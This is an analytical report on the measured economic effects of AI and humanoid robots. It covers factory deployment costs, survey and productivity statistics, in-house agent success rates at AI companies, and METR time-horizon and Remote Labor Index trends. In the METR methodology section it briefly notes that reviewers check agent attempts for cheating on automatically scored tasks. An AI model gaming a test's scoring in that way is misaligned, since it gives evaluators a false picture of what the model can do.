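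The most convincing commercial use in the Reuters investigation is outside factories. Wheeled robots from the Chinese company Galbot pick medicines from pharmacy shelves in more than two dozen cities. They take about a minute for each medicine and, according to Galbot, succeed more than 95% of the time. The shelves don't move and a computer sends each order, so the robot needs to adapt only to the product. But at a 95% success rate, a robot that worked for eight hours without a break would fail about 24 times.

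### What an hour of robot work costs

To work out whether a robot pays for itself, a factory manager needs its speed, its running time and the amount of help it needs. The published figures leave most of this out:

| Deployment | Robots | Running time | Speed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Spartanburg, loading sheet metal (2025) | Not published | 1,250 hours | One cycle per 150 seconds on average, including any waiting | Target of zero, result not published |
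| BMW Spartanburg, sorting parts (2026 test) | Not published | 4–5 hours per charge, total not published | Slower than a person | Not published |
| BMW Leipzig, batteries and components (2026 pilot) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Schaeffler, loading machines (plan) | At least 1,000 over seven years | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Zeekr, sorting and moving boxes (2025 test) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
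| Liuzhou training centre (April 2026) | More than 100 | Not published | 20% of a person's on simple tasks | Trainers steer the robots |

An example therefore has to use assumptions. Suppose that a European factory runs two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, and that an hour of labour costs it $30. It buys humanoids on these terms:

- Each robot costs $46,000, the average price in 2025 of the Kuavo, a full-size Chinese humanoid.
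- It lasts three years, which is much longer than Figure 02 stayed at BMW.
- It works at half a person's speed.
- It needs to recharge after about half a shift, so each workstation has two robots that take turns.
- It needs six interventions per shift. Each one stops the robot for ten minutes and occupies a worker for the same time.

Two robots cost $92,000, or about $61 per shift over 1,500 shifts. Interventions take an hour of a worker's time each shift, which adds $30. For this $91, the factory gets seven hours of robot work, equal to three and a half hours of a person's work. Each hour of human work replaced therefore costs $26, which is $4 less than paying a worker for that hour.

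The next table makes each assumption twice as bad and then twice as good, leaving the others unchanged.

| Assumption | Cost per hour if twice as bad | Cost per hour if twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (25% or 100% of a person's) | $52 | $13 |
| Price ($92,000 or $23,000) | $44 | $17 |
| Working life (1.5 or 6 years) | $44 | $17 |
| Robots per workstation because of charging (4 or 1) | $44 | $17 |
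| Interventions per shift (12 or 3) | $40 | $20 |

Speed matters most, because the factory pays the same for the robots and the helper however much work gets done. With the other assumptions unchanged, the robots have to reach about 43% of a person's speed to break even. At the 20% reported from Liuzhou, the work a person does in an hour would cost $65.

Even a free robot that works at 20% of a person's speed takes more labour than it saves if it needs more than eight of these interventions per shift. Eight interventions take 80 minutes of a worker's time, and in the remaining 400 minutes the robot does the work a person would do in 80 minutes.

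The result also depends on local wages. If labour costs $8 an hour, the robot in the example would have to work about 24% faster than a person to break even. American factories pay more for labour, but in July 2026 the US government banned imports of new Chinese humanoids. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts alone for one version of Tesla's Optimus cost $50,000 to $60,000.

Humanoid prices are falling, and cheaper models already exist. EngineAI's basic full-size model, which the company suggests using as a guard or museum guide, costs $26,600 (Fortune, 2026). At the high end, UBTech's 2025 humanoid revenue comes to about $113,000 per full-size robot shipped, though that may include other equipment and services. At that price, the cost in the example would be $52 an hour.

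The example leaves out installation, repairs, electricity and damaged parts. If installation and repairs cost as much as the robots, the effective price doubles. It also holds only if the work can wait. At a station with an 84-second limit, a half-speed robot would hold up the whole line unless a second one worked beside it.

### Purpose-built or general-purpose

A purpose-built machine is hard to beat at a task that never changes. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". The head of the Shenzhen Robotics Association told Reuters that factory managers judge robots by uptime and reliability, and that conventional arms usually do better on both. China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025 but only 12,800 humanoids, according to MERICS.

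General-purpose robots make the most sense where no single task would keep a robot busy all day. Robert told Koetsier that Hexagon wants the 1,000 robots to move to wherever the factory is short of workers, and to inspect parts as well as carry them, rather than each repeat one task.

The advantage of a flexible robot over purpose-built machines depends partly on its speed. Suppose a plant runs two eight-hour shifts and has four tasks in different places, each needing four hours of human work a day. Four purpose-built machines would each be idle for most of the two shifts. One mobile robot working at a person's speed could do all four tasks in 16 hours, ignoring travel and charging. At half that speed it could do only two, so the plant would need a second robot and lose much of the advantage.

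A human shape might help a robot where rebuilding the surroundings would be expensive. Poe Zhao sees a use for humanoids in homes and care facilities, which have stairs, doors and tools made for people. The Chinese utility State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs for work such as inspecting substations. State media forecast that each machine would save at least $74,000 a year in labour, but the robots have not yet done the work.

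Some investors argue that humanoids are worth buying before they are useful, because only robots in use can collect the data needed to improve them. This may make sense for a government or a robot manufacturer, but it is a poor reason for a factory to buy a humanoid unless the manufacturer shares the benefit by charging less.

Flexible software doesn't have to come with a flexible body, though the argument often treats the two as inseparable. AEON already has wheels instead of legs. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands, and its product chief has said "it's not clear that legs are" useful in a factory. Figure says a conventional six-axis arm can't do the sorting task at Spartanburg, but it has published no comparison with an arm on a wheeled base.

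New software can also make conventional machines more flexible. CUNY describes two American start-ups that do this. Path Robotics sells welding machines that inspect each part and adjust to differences between parts. Trener Robotics makes software that lets users give plain-English instructions to robot arms from the four largest manufacturers. Such products could give a machine shop with short production runs some of the benefit of a general-purpose robot with legs, without the cost of the legs or the risk of the robot falling.

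### Inspection and maintenance

Factory AI has an easier task when it only has to detect a possible problem and alert a person. BMW's AIQX system uses cameras and other sensors to check cars on the line by sight and sound, and alerts workers through their smart devices. BMW has made AIQX a company standard and may offer it to suppliers, so it is well past the pilot stage. The task is easier because the system looks at similar products from the same positions every day, and a worker can recheck a doubtful case before anyone scraps a part.

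Torka's account doesn't include how many faults AIQX finds or how often it raises a false alarm. Both matter because serious faults are rare. Suppose one part in 1,000 is defective, and a system catches 95% of the defective parts but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Workers would have to check more than ten good parts for every bad one the system found. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would bring this down to about one. A vendor's detection rate alone is therefore not enough to estimate the workload.

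Maintenance systems monitor equipment for early signs of wear so that a factory can replace a part before it fails. In an account of its Munich plant, BMW Group says technicians were fitting sensors to more than 600 welding tongs, which robots use in the body shop. A worker previously checked the tongs by eye. The sensors measure friction three times per shift, and software checks the readings for anything unusual. An unexpected failure is expensive because many of the robots are hard to reach, and changing the tongs can take hours.

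Checking 600 tongs three times per shift produces 1,800 readings. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, someone would inspect healthy tongs about twice per shift, which is worthwhile if the system prevents even an occasional line stoppage. The best measure of success would be how often lines with the sensors stop unexpectedly compared with similar lines without them. The number of sensors shows only how widely BMW uses the system.

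AIQX and the Munich system catch faults before much later work is wasted, which fits the theoretical argument for automating early steps first. A person still does the repair. Judging by the robot in the Nestlé workshop and AEON's pilot at Schaeffler, mobile robots may extend this kind of inspection to places without fixed cameras.

### Fitting new machines into existing factories

BMW found that moving the Figure 02 robot from the laboratory to production went faster than expected, but the company was unusually well prepared. It chose the body shop because work there was already highly automated and the workers were used to new technology. Driverless vehicles already brought almost all the material to the line. BMW had also spent years combining separate data systems into one, and it connected the robot through standard interfaces.

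Even there, BMW had to involve its specialists in computing, workplace safety, production and logistics from the start. BMW puts new robots through a theoretical review, laboratory tests on real BMW tasks, a trial in the plant and then a pilot. Hexagon's AEON robot, unveiled in June 2025, had its first trial in Leipzig that December and was due to begin its pilot in summer 2026. The year or so from unveiling to pilot is short for a car plant, but the AI models that control robots change several times in that period.

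Older factories often lack the connections between machines that BMW already had. At Spartanburg, the robot starts loading when the door of the welding station opens. A robot that tends an old lathe also needs signals showing when the cut has finished, whether the clamp has released and whether it is safe to reach inside. If the lathe can't send them, somebody has to add sensors or wiring and then check that a fault in one machine will stop the other. The next lathe may need a different solution, so the work is hard to repeat across many machines.

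Staff need training too. Schaeffler uses its training site both to teach the AEON robot new tasks and to teach employees to operate and train it. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of training staff over hundreds of robots, but a shop with four machinists would have to take one of them off paid work to learn.

Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers told CUNY that small firms, which larger companies depend on for parts and materials, have always adopted new technology later. Kyle Crum, who runs a precision manufacturing firm in Wisconsin, said that developers often promise solutions unrelated to manufacturers' problems. Owners like him want to know beforehand that a new machine will improve their profits. Until robot companies publish speeds and intervention counts from working factories, customers will have to run their own trials to find out, and small shops are the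 least able to afford them.

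## What company data and official statistics show

Surveys and official statistics cover far more firms than the factory trials, but their questions are much vaguer. By November 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used AI for something. Most of these businesses used it to help their staff rather than replace them. Output per hour was growing at close to its long-run rate across the US economy and was flat in manufacturing.

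### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey every two weeks to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses on its panel (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The bureau asks whether each business used AI in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to a consultant's table of the results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

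The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the Bureau words the question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", which was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then began asking about "any" business function, and about 30% of those firms said yes in February 2026. Most of that increase probably came from the new question. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. This made little difference, with 24.6% of all businesses saying yes just before the change and 24.2% just after.

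Other surveys asked about the effects of AI as well as its use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed extra questions that the Census Bureau added over the winter. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives with the help of central banks. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) combined two surveys by the data company S&P Global.

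| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nationally representative sample of US businesses | Where the firm uses AI, and whether AI has changed its tasks or headcount | 18% use it. Of the users, 66% only assist people with tasks. AI reduced employment in 2% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Whether the firm uses AI, and its effect over the past three years | 69% use it. More than 90% saw no effect on jobs, and 89% saw none on sales per employee |
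| De Lima and colleagues, purchasing managers, autumn 2025 | Firms in 12 countries, number not given | Whether AI raised or lowered productivity and headcount | Net balance of +40 points for productivity and −5 for headcount |
| De Lima and colleagues, AI projects, 2026 | About 900 to 1,000 organisations that had invested in AI | How autonomous the projects are and whether they work | About 21% fully autonomous, 37% live and delivering value |

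The 18% and the 69% cover the same months, so the difference must come from the samples and questions. Large firms use AI more, and weighting firms by number of employees raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%. Yotzov and colleagues also asked about current use in general, rather than use in the last two weeks. They note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

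The productivity results also seem to conflict. A net balance of +40 means the share of firms reporting higher productivity exceeded the share reporting lower productivity by 40 percentage points. But only 28% of the purchasing managers' firms planned to invest in AI in the following year, so the balance probably covers only firms that had already invested. Forty per cent of 28% is about 11% of all firms, which is also the share of executives in Yotzov's study who reported any effect on productivity. A net balance also ignores the size of changes, so a firm that gained 1% counts as much as one that doubled its output.

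### Factories and offices

Office-based industries use AI the most. In spring 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used it, compared with 19.8% of all businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Manufacturing's rate of AI use was below the national average in the winter survey, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census*, but it may be catching up. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) finds that, among five large industries, workers' use of generative AI grew fastest in manufacturing over the year.

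Manufacturers that adopt AI report about the same effects as service firms. In the purchasing managers' survey, the net balance for productivity was +35 in manufacturing and +38 in services, and for employment it was −7 in manufacturing and −6 in services. Differences this small mean little, especially because the samples or weights seem to differ. The global productivity balance was +40, which is higher than either sector's.

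None of these surveys shows how much of the AI in manufacturing is used on the shop floor. Across all industries, the most common uses in Bonney's data were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and computing (41%). A machine shop that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements still counts as an AI user. De Lima and colleagues say language models can struggle with specialised work in manufacturing and energy, partly because their training included little relevant data.

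Of the jobs that firms say they cut because of AI, 23% were in administration and 11% in production and manufacturing. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), robotics and autonomous vehicles show relatively large gaps between current adoption and the higher adoption firms expect in three years.

### Stanford's indicators

The Stanford lab also tracks jobs through payroll records from 25,000 US firms. These firms employed 4.6 million of the tracked workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Since then, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The gap is much wider for workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and rose by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. At those rates, employment for this age group would be about 12% lower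 in the most exposed occupations by April 2026 than in November 2022, and about 7% higher in the least exposed.

Employment fell most among young software developers and customer service workers, which fits with AI advancing first in work done on a computer. But economists still disagree about the cause. A Danish study found the same age pattern but did not find it linked to whether a firm encouraged AI use. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

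The lab tracks 12 indicators of economy-wide "transformation", which it defines as explosive growth driven by AI, in which machines replace labour so well that adding more machines is enough to keep output growing. As of May 2026, seven indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

- **No evidence:** total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain, showed no break from recent levels.
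- **Mild evidence:** computers and similar equipment made up a growing share of business equipment, but the share had only returned to its level of the early 2000s.
- **Strong evidence:** the share of income going to owners of capital kept rising. It had been rising long before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about current AI.

Explosive growth is also a very high bar. AI could take over a large part of office work without meeting it.

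### The productivity J-curve

When a firm adopts a major new technology, its productivity can fall before it rises, because the firm has to reorganise first. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 parts a day. For a year, ten of the workers prepare for a new system by cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and training their colleagues. The other 90 make 900 parts a day, so output per worker falls by 10%. The new system then raises output to 1,120 parts a day with the original 100 workers. Official statistics count the hours invested in better procedures and skills but mostly leave out the value of what those hours produced. They therefore show a drop in the first year and growth of 24% in the second, although the lasting gain over the original output is 12%.

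McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a dip in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. In the simplest comparison, adopting AI was associated with a 1.33 percentage point drop in productivity. After they corrected for the fact that firms with high hopes for AI tend to adopt it first, the estimated short-run loss was as large as 60 points. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the method, the study is better evidence that the dip exists than of how large it is.

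The losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. Surviving firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time, but leaving out firms that closed makes these gains look better. The 2021 data were collected at least four years after those firms adopted AI, and the data don't show when in that period the recovery came.

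The data also predate ChatGPT. A language model that helps with quotes and programs may need less reorganisation than the machine vision and other industrial systems of 2017, which would make the dip shorter, but an agent that takes over a whole workflow may need more.

### OpenAI's measurement of its own agents

AI companies can measure how often agents finish the work people give them, which national surveys can't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated this in November for the company's own researchers. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

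When tasks doubled in length, the agents' success rate therefore fell less than Ord's constant-risk model predicts. Under that model, a success rate of 46% at one length would fall to 21% at twice the length. This could be because agents recover from mistakes, or because researchers hand over long tasks only when they look easy.

Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring, like factory inspection, only requires noticing a problem and reporting it.

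OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to better models. For example, if monitoring went from 20% to 40% of the tasks and writing this kind of code made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to about 47% with no change in the agents. But in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

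The September report used an AI agent to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out unclear cases. OpenAI has since updated the method, but lenient grading could still cause errors, as it did on the Remote Labor Index. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Agents that need help can still be very useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though staff complained about the agents' research judgment. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which few other employers could justify.

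Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself produced some of the ratings used in the estimate.

### Output per hour

If AI were saving large amounts of labour across the economy, output per hour should eventually rise faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4% on 8 December.

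| Period | Nonfarm business, growth per year | Manufacturing, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 (revised) | 2.4% | −0.1% |

Productivity growth since 2019 has been clearly faster than in the previous business cycle, but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Manufacturing productivity had already stagnated for more than a decade before ChatGPT, so current AI can't have started the stagnation. A J-curve, in which a new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it, could explain why manufacturing productivity is still flat, but so could AI having no effect on factories.

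Quarterly productivity figures are revised too heavily to settle the question. The first estimate of US productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 was an annualised 3.6% for nonfarm business and 0.3% for manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised these to 4.9% and −0.5%.

An AI effect of the size executives expect would be hard to see in such data. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predicted a productivity gain of 1.4% over three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. The December revision alone moved the annual figure by 0.3 points.

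OpenAI's doubled success rate is compatible with ordinary national growth because the tasks it measures make up a tiny part of the economy. If agents saved 10% of the working time in occupations that account for 10% of all hours, after subtracting the time spent checking their work, output per hour would see a one-time rise of about 1%. Spread over two years, that would add half a percentage point to annual growth.

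### Why the statistics lag, and what they can't reveal

Much of the evidence on AI's effects is already old. De Lima and colleagues published in June 2026, but the purchasing managers in their study answered in autumn 2025, when agents still failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. The executives in Yotzov's study were describing the previous three years, when most available models were even weaker.

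Firms also plan adoption months ahead. In the winter survey, businesses expected AI use to reach 22% within six months, and it reached 21.8% in late July. So even a very capable model released in November will have little effect on that year's statistics.

The same tool can spread at different speeds. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent, while use at other organisations is lower and more uneven. Most of those organisations could buy the same software, so the difference must come largely from skills, cost, habits and the kind of work they do. Confidence can also fall while models improve, as De Lima and colleagues found that 16% of organisations completely trusted AI models from outside suppliers in 2026, down from 24% in 2023.

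The share of work that AI does is roughly the share of tasks it can do, multiplied by the share of firms that use it and the share of suitable tasks those firms hand over. With a quarter of firms using AI, it would do 1.25% of the work if it could do half of all tasks and those firms handed over a tenth of them. It would also do 1.25% if it could do only 5% of tasks and they handed over all of them. National statistics would look the same in both cases, even though AI could do ten times as many tasks in the first.

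A small Italian electrical manufacturer said in the purchasing managers' survey that it couldn't use AI on some projects because they were confidential, and couldn't use it to develop software because the answers would be wrong. A better model would remove only the second obstacle, but a survey that just records the firm as a non-user doesn't distinguish between the two.

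## How fast the measured limits are shrinking

Official statistics combine what AI can do with how much firms use it. Running the same test on each new model avoids this problem, and a long series of scores shows how fast AI is improving. The best series is for software, where the length of task that AI completes 50% of the time was doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. Scores for whole freelance projects cover one year, and those for machining plans and robots are mostly isolated results.

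### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing professionals it hires to do it. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.

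An agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*).

*T* is the time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *T*. *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is *T* × 0.25^(1/*b*), which is a quarter of *T* if *b* is 1 and a tenth if *b* is 0.6.

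A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks close to its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's contractors also see each task for the first time, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

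### From one hour to 27

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The February figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR, in Planned Obsolescence. The last row is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | First measured | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
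|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Spring 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Not given here |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks | Not given here |

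In METR's original data, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the larger 2026 collection, they had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between those two figures.

Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's figure. The two rates can differ because the first and last horizons come from different tasks, and because a trend fitted to many models may not pass through both.

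The new tasks were necessary because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the older collection. That collection has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them.

### The growth rate is more certain than the level

METR treats its figures for how long tasks take people as exact, although some are based on a few attempts or on guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, takes this uncertainty into account. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

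An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. But at the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so it would change forecast dates little. It would be more serious if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

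A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models covered most of the range from two to 30 minutes between the release of GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes, and early 2025. Growth in those two years was less impressive than it looks on the chart, but this does not apply to the later rise from one hour to 27 hours.

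### Work that software cannot score

METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, and AI does worse when people judge the work as a whole. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed its automatic tests.

METR's November update added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

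OpenAI's success rates on its own researchers' two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks give a rough idea of the horizon on real work. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of 27 hours. The increase implies a doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend.

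The gap is much larger at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extended METR's chart using models' general benchmark scores and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes and Google's is about nine, so the estimate is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. Comparing each company's models with the benchmark estimates for those same models narrows the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

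Some of this gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less, so it is the better guide to how fast agents are improving at this work.

### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, in which people judge whether a client would accept the AI's work, allows a similar calculation for whole projects. The best score rose from 2.5% at the end of October 2025 to 15.8% in early July 2026, about 8.2 months later (covered in the newsletter Import AI, 6 July 2026). The projected date for reaching 90% depends on what is assumed to stay constant.

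- **Exponential growth:** The score doubles at a constant rate. It rose by a factor of 6.3, or 2.66 doublings, which is one every 3.1 months. Going from 15.8% to 90% takes 2.51 more doublings, or 7.7 months, and ends around March 2027.
- **Logistic growth:** The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), double at a constant rate, so the score follows an S-shaped curve and flattens near 100%. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.188, doubling every 2.9 months. A score of 90% means odds of 9, which takes 5.6 more doublings, or 16 months, and ends around November 2027.
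- **A straight line:** The score gains 1.62 percentage points a month. The remaining 74.2 points take about 46 months and end around May 2030.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on 9 November 2026, which provides a first check on these curves. The last column below shows each curve redrawn through the October 2025 and November 2026 scores.

| Curve | Prediction for 9 November 2026 | 90% reached, first two scores | 90% reached, redrawn |
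|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 40% | March 2027 | February 2027 |
| Logistic | 34% | November 2027 | August 2027 |
| Straight line | 23% | May 2030 | February 2028 |

The exponential curve came closest, but it cannot hold for long because it would pass 100% about two weeks after reaching 90%. The logistic curve was seven points too low. That miss does not rule it out, because with only 240 projects, chance can move the July score by about five points and the November score by about six. The logistic curve is more sensible for the years ahead because it never passes 100%. On the redrawn logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% would take another nine months.

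This check depends entirely on one model. The next best score in November was Opus 5.5's 21.3%, slightly below even the straight line. A buyer with access to every model can use the best one, but a trend that depends on a single product could easily stop.

Another reason for caution is that part of the rise may come from a better scaffold rather than better models. Between October and July, the best score was 4.17%, from Opus 4.6. Most of the rise came in July, when the Center for AI Safety tested three new models with its improved scaffold and larger budgets. If the new scaffold alone would have lifted the October 2025 score from 2.5% to 5%, the score would have doubled every 4.9 months because of the models themselves, and the exponential curve would reach 90% in July 2027 instead of March. The Center has apparently not rerun the older models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

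The 22 projects on which nobody judged Fable 5 have a much smaller effect. Counting them all as failures delays the date projected by the exponential trend by less than a month. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that these projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

It is also unclear whether people would score 90%, because nobody appears to have had a second group of freelancers redo the projects and evaluators compare their work with the originals. If competent professionals scored only 85%, the last five points would reflect differences in taste more than any lack of ability in the AI.

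### Looking for time horizons outside software

METR's 2025 comparison of fields found that horizons for computer use, in which an agent clicks and types in ordinary programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by the group Grid Robotics, says the horizons were growing at similar rates. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if horizons in both fields doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would trail by about two years. With a 40-fold gap, it would trail by 19 months.

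Freelance projects have no horizon, because AI does no worse on longer ones, so the 41.3% can't be converted into hours.

Robots do not yet have a horizon in METR's sense either. Grid Robotics recommends measuring robots' tasks by how long a skilled person would need, but current tests are too short for this measure to be very informative. RoboDojo, a set of simulated arm tasks, allows 8 to 76 seconds of movement per task, so a perfect score would show a horizon of about a minute at most. One kitchen test is longer, with 25 consecutive tasks over three hours. None of the benchmarks in the review covers a job that lasts for days, or several jobs that share equipment and deadlines.

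*Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring tasks instead by how long a robot has to keep track of its surroundings, including things it can't currently see and things that have changed since it last looked. A robot tending a lathe, for example, has to remember which bars it has already measured and notice if someone moves one. In 8,820 attempts by 15 models, measures of this kind were more closely related to success than the number of actions or subgoals. They may also suit robots better than the time a task takes a person, since something a person can do in a second, such as feeling whether a clamp has seated, can be hard for a robot. The first results came out only in August 2026, so there is no trend yet.

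### Comparing fields

| Field | What is comparable | Change | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with checkable answers | Same method, many models since 2019 | 1 hour to as much as 27 hours, March 2025 to November 2026 | Long trend |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI | Same company, though the tasks may have changed | 23% to 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, March to October 2026 | Short trend |
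| Whole freelance projects | Same 240 projects, different scaffold | 2.5% to 41.3%, October 2025 to November 2026 | Short trend that depends on one model |
| Single office tasks (GDPval) | Same test, different models | 47.6% in September 2025 to about 74% in a 2026 update | Two points |
| 3D models from drawings | Same 40 tasks and scaffold | 63% (Opus 5) to 85% (Opus 5.5) | Two points |
| Machining plans | Different parts and marking | No usable plan in 2025, some for a simple part in 2026 | Scattered points |
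| Robot control (RoboDojo) | Same way of controlling the arm | 0.9% (an earlier model) to 22.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Two points |

The percentage gains don't show which ability is improving fastest, because a score rises fastest when many tasks are just within reach. The rise from 0.9% to 22.5% on RoboDojo multiplies the odds of success by more than 30, while a rise from 63% to 85% multiplies them by a little over three. Robot control may have improved faster, or RoboDojo's tasks may just be more alike in difficulty, so that one new skill made many of them solvable.

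Evidence of progress is weakest for machining plans, because apparently nobody has repeated the same test on successive AI models. The best indirect evidence is progress in reading drawings and building 3D models, which come before planning. Rerunning Karvonen's brass-rod prompt on every major AI model released since April 2025 would cost very little and would provide the first direct measure of the trend in machining.

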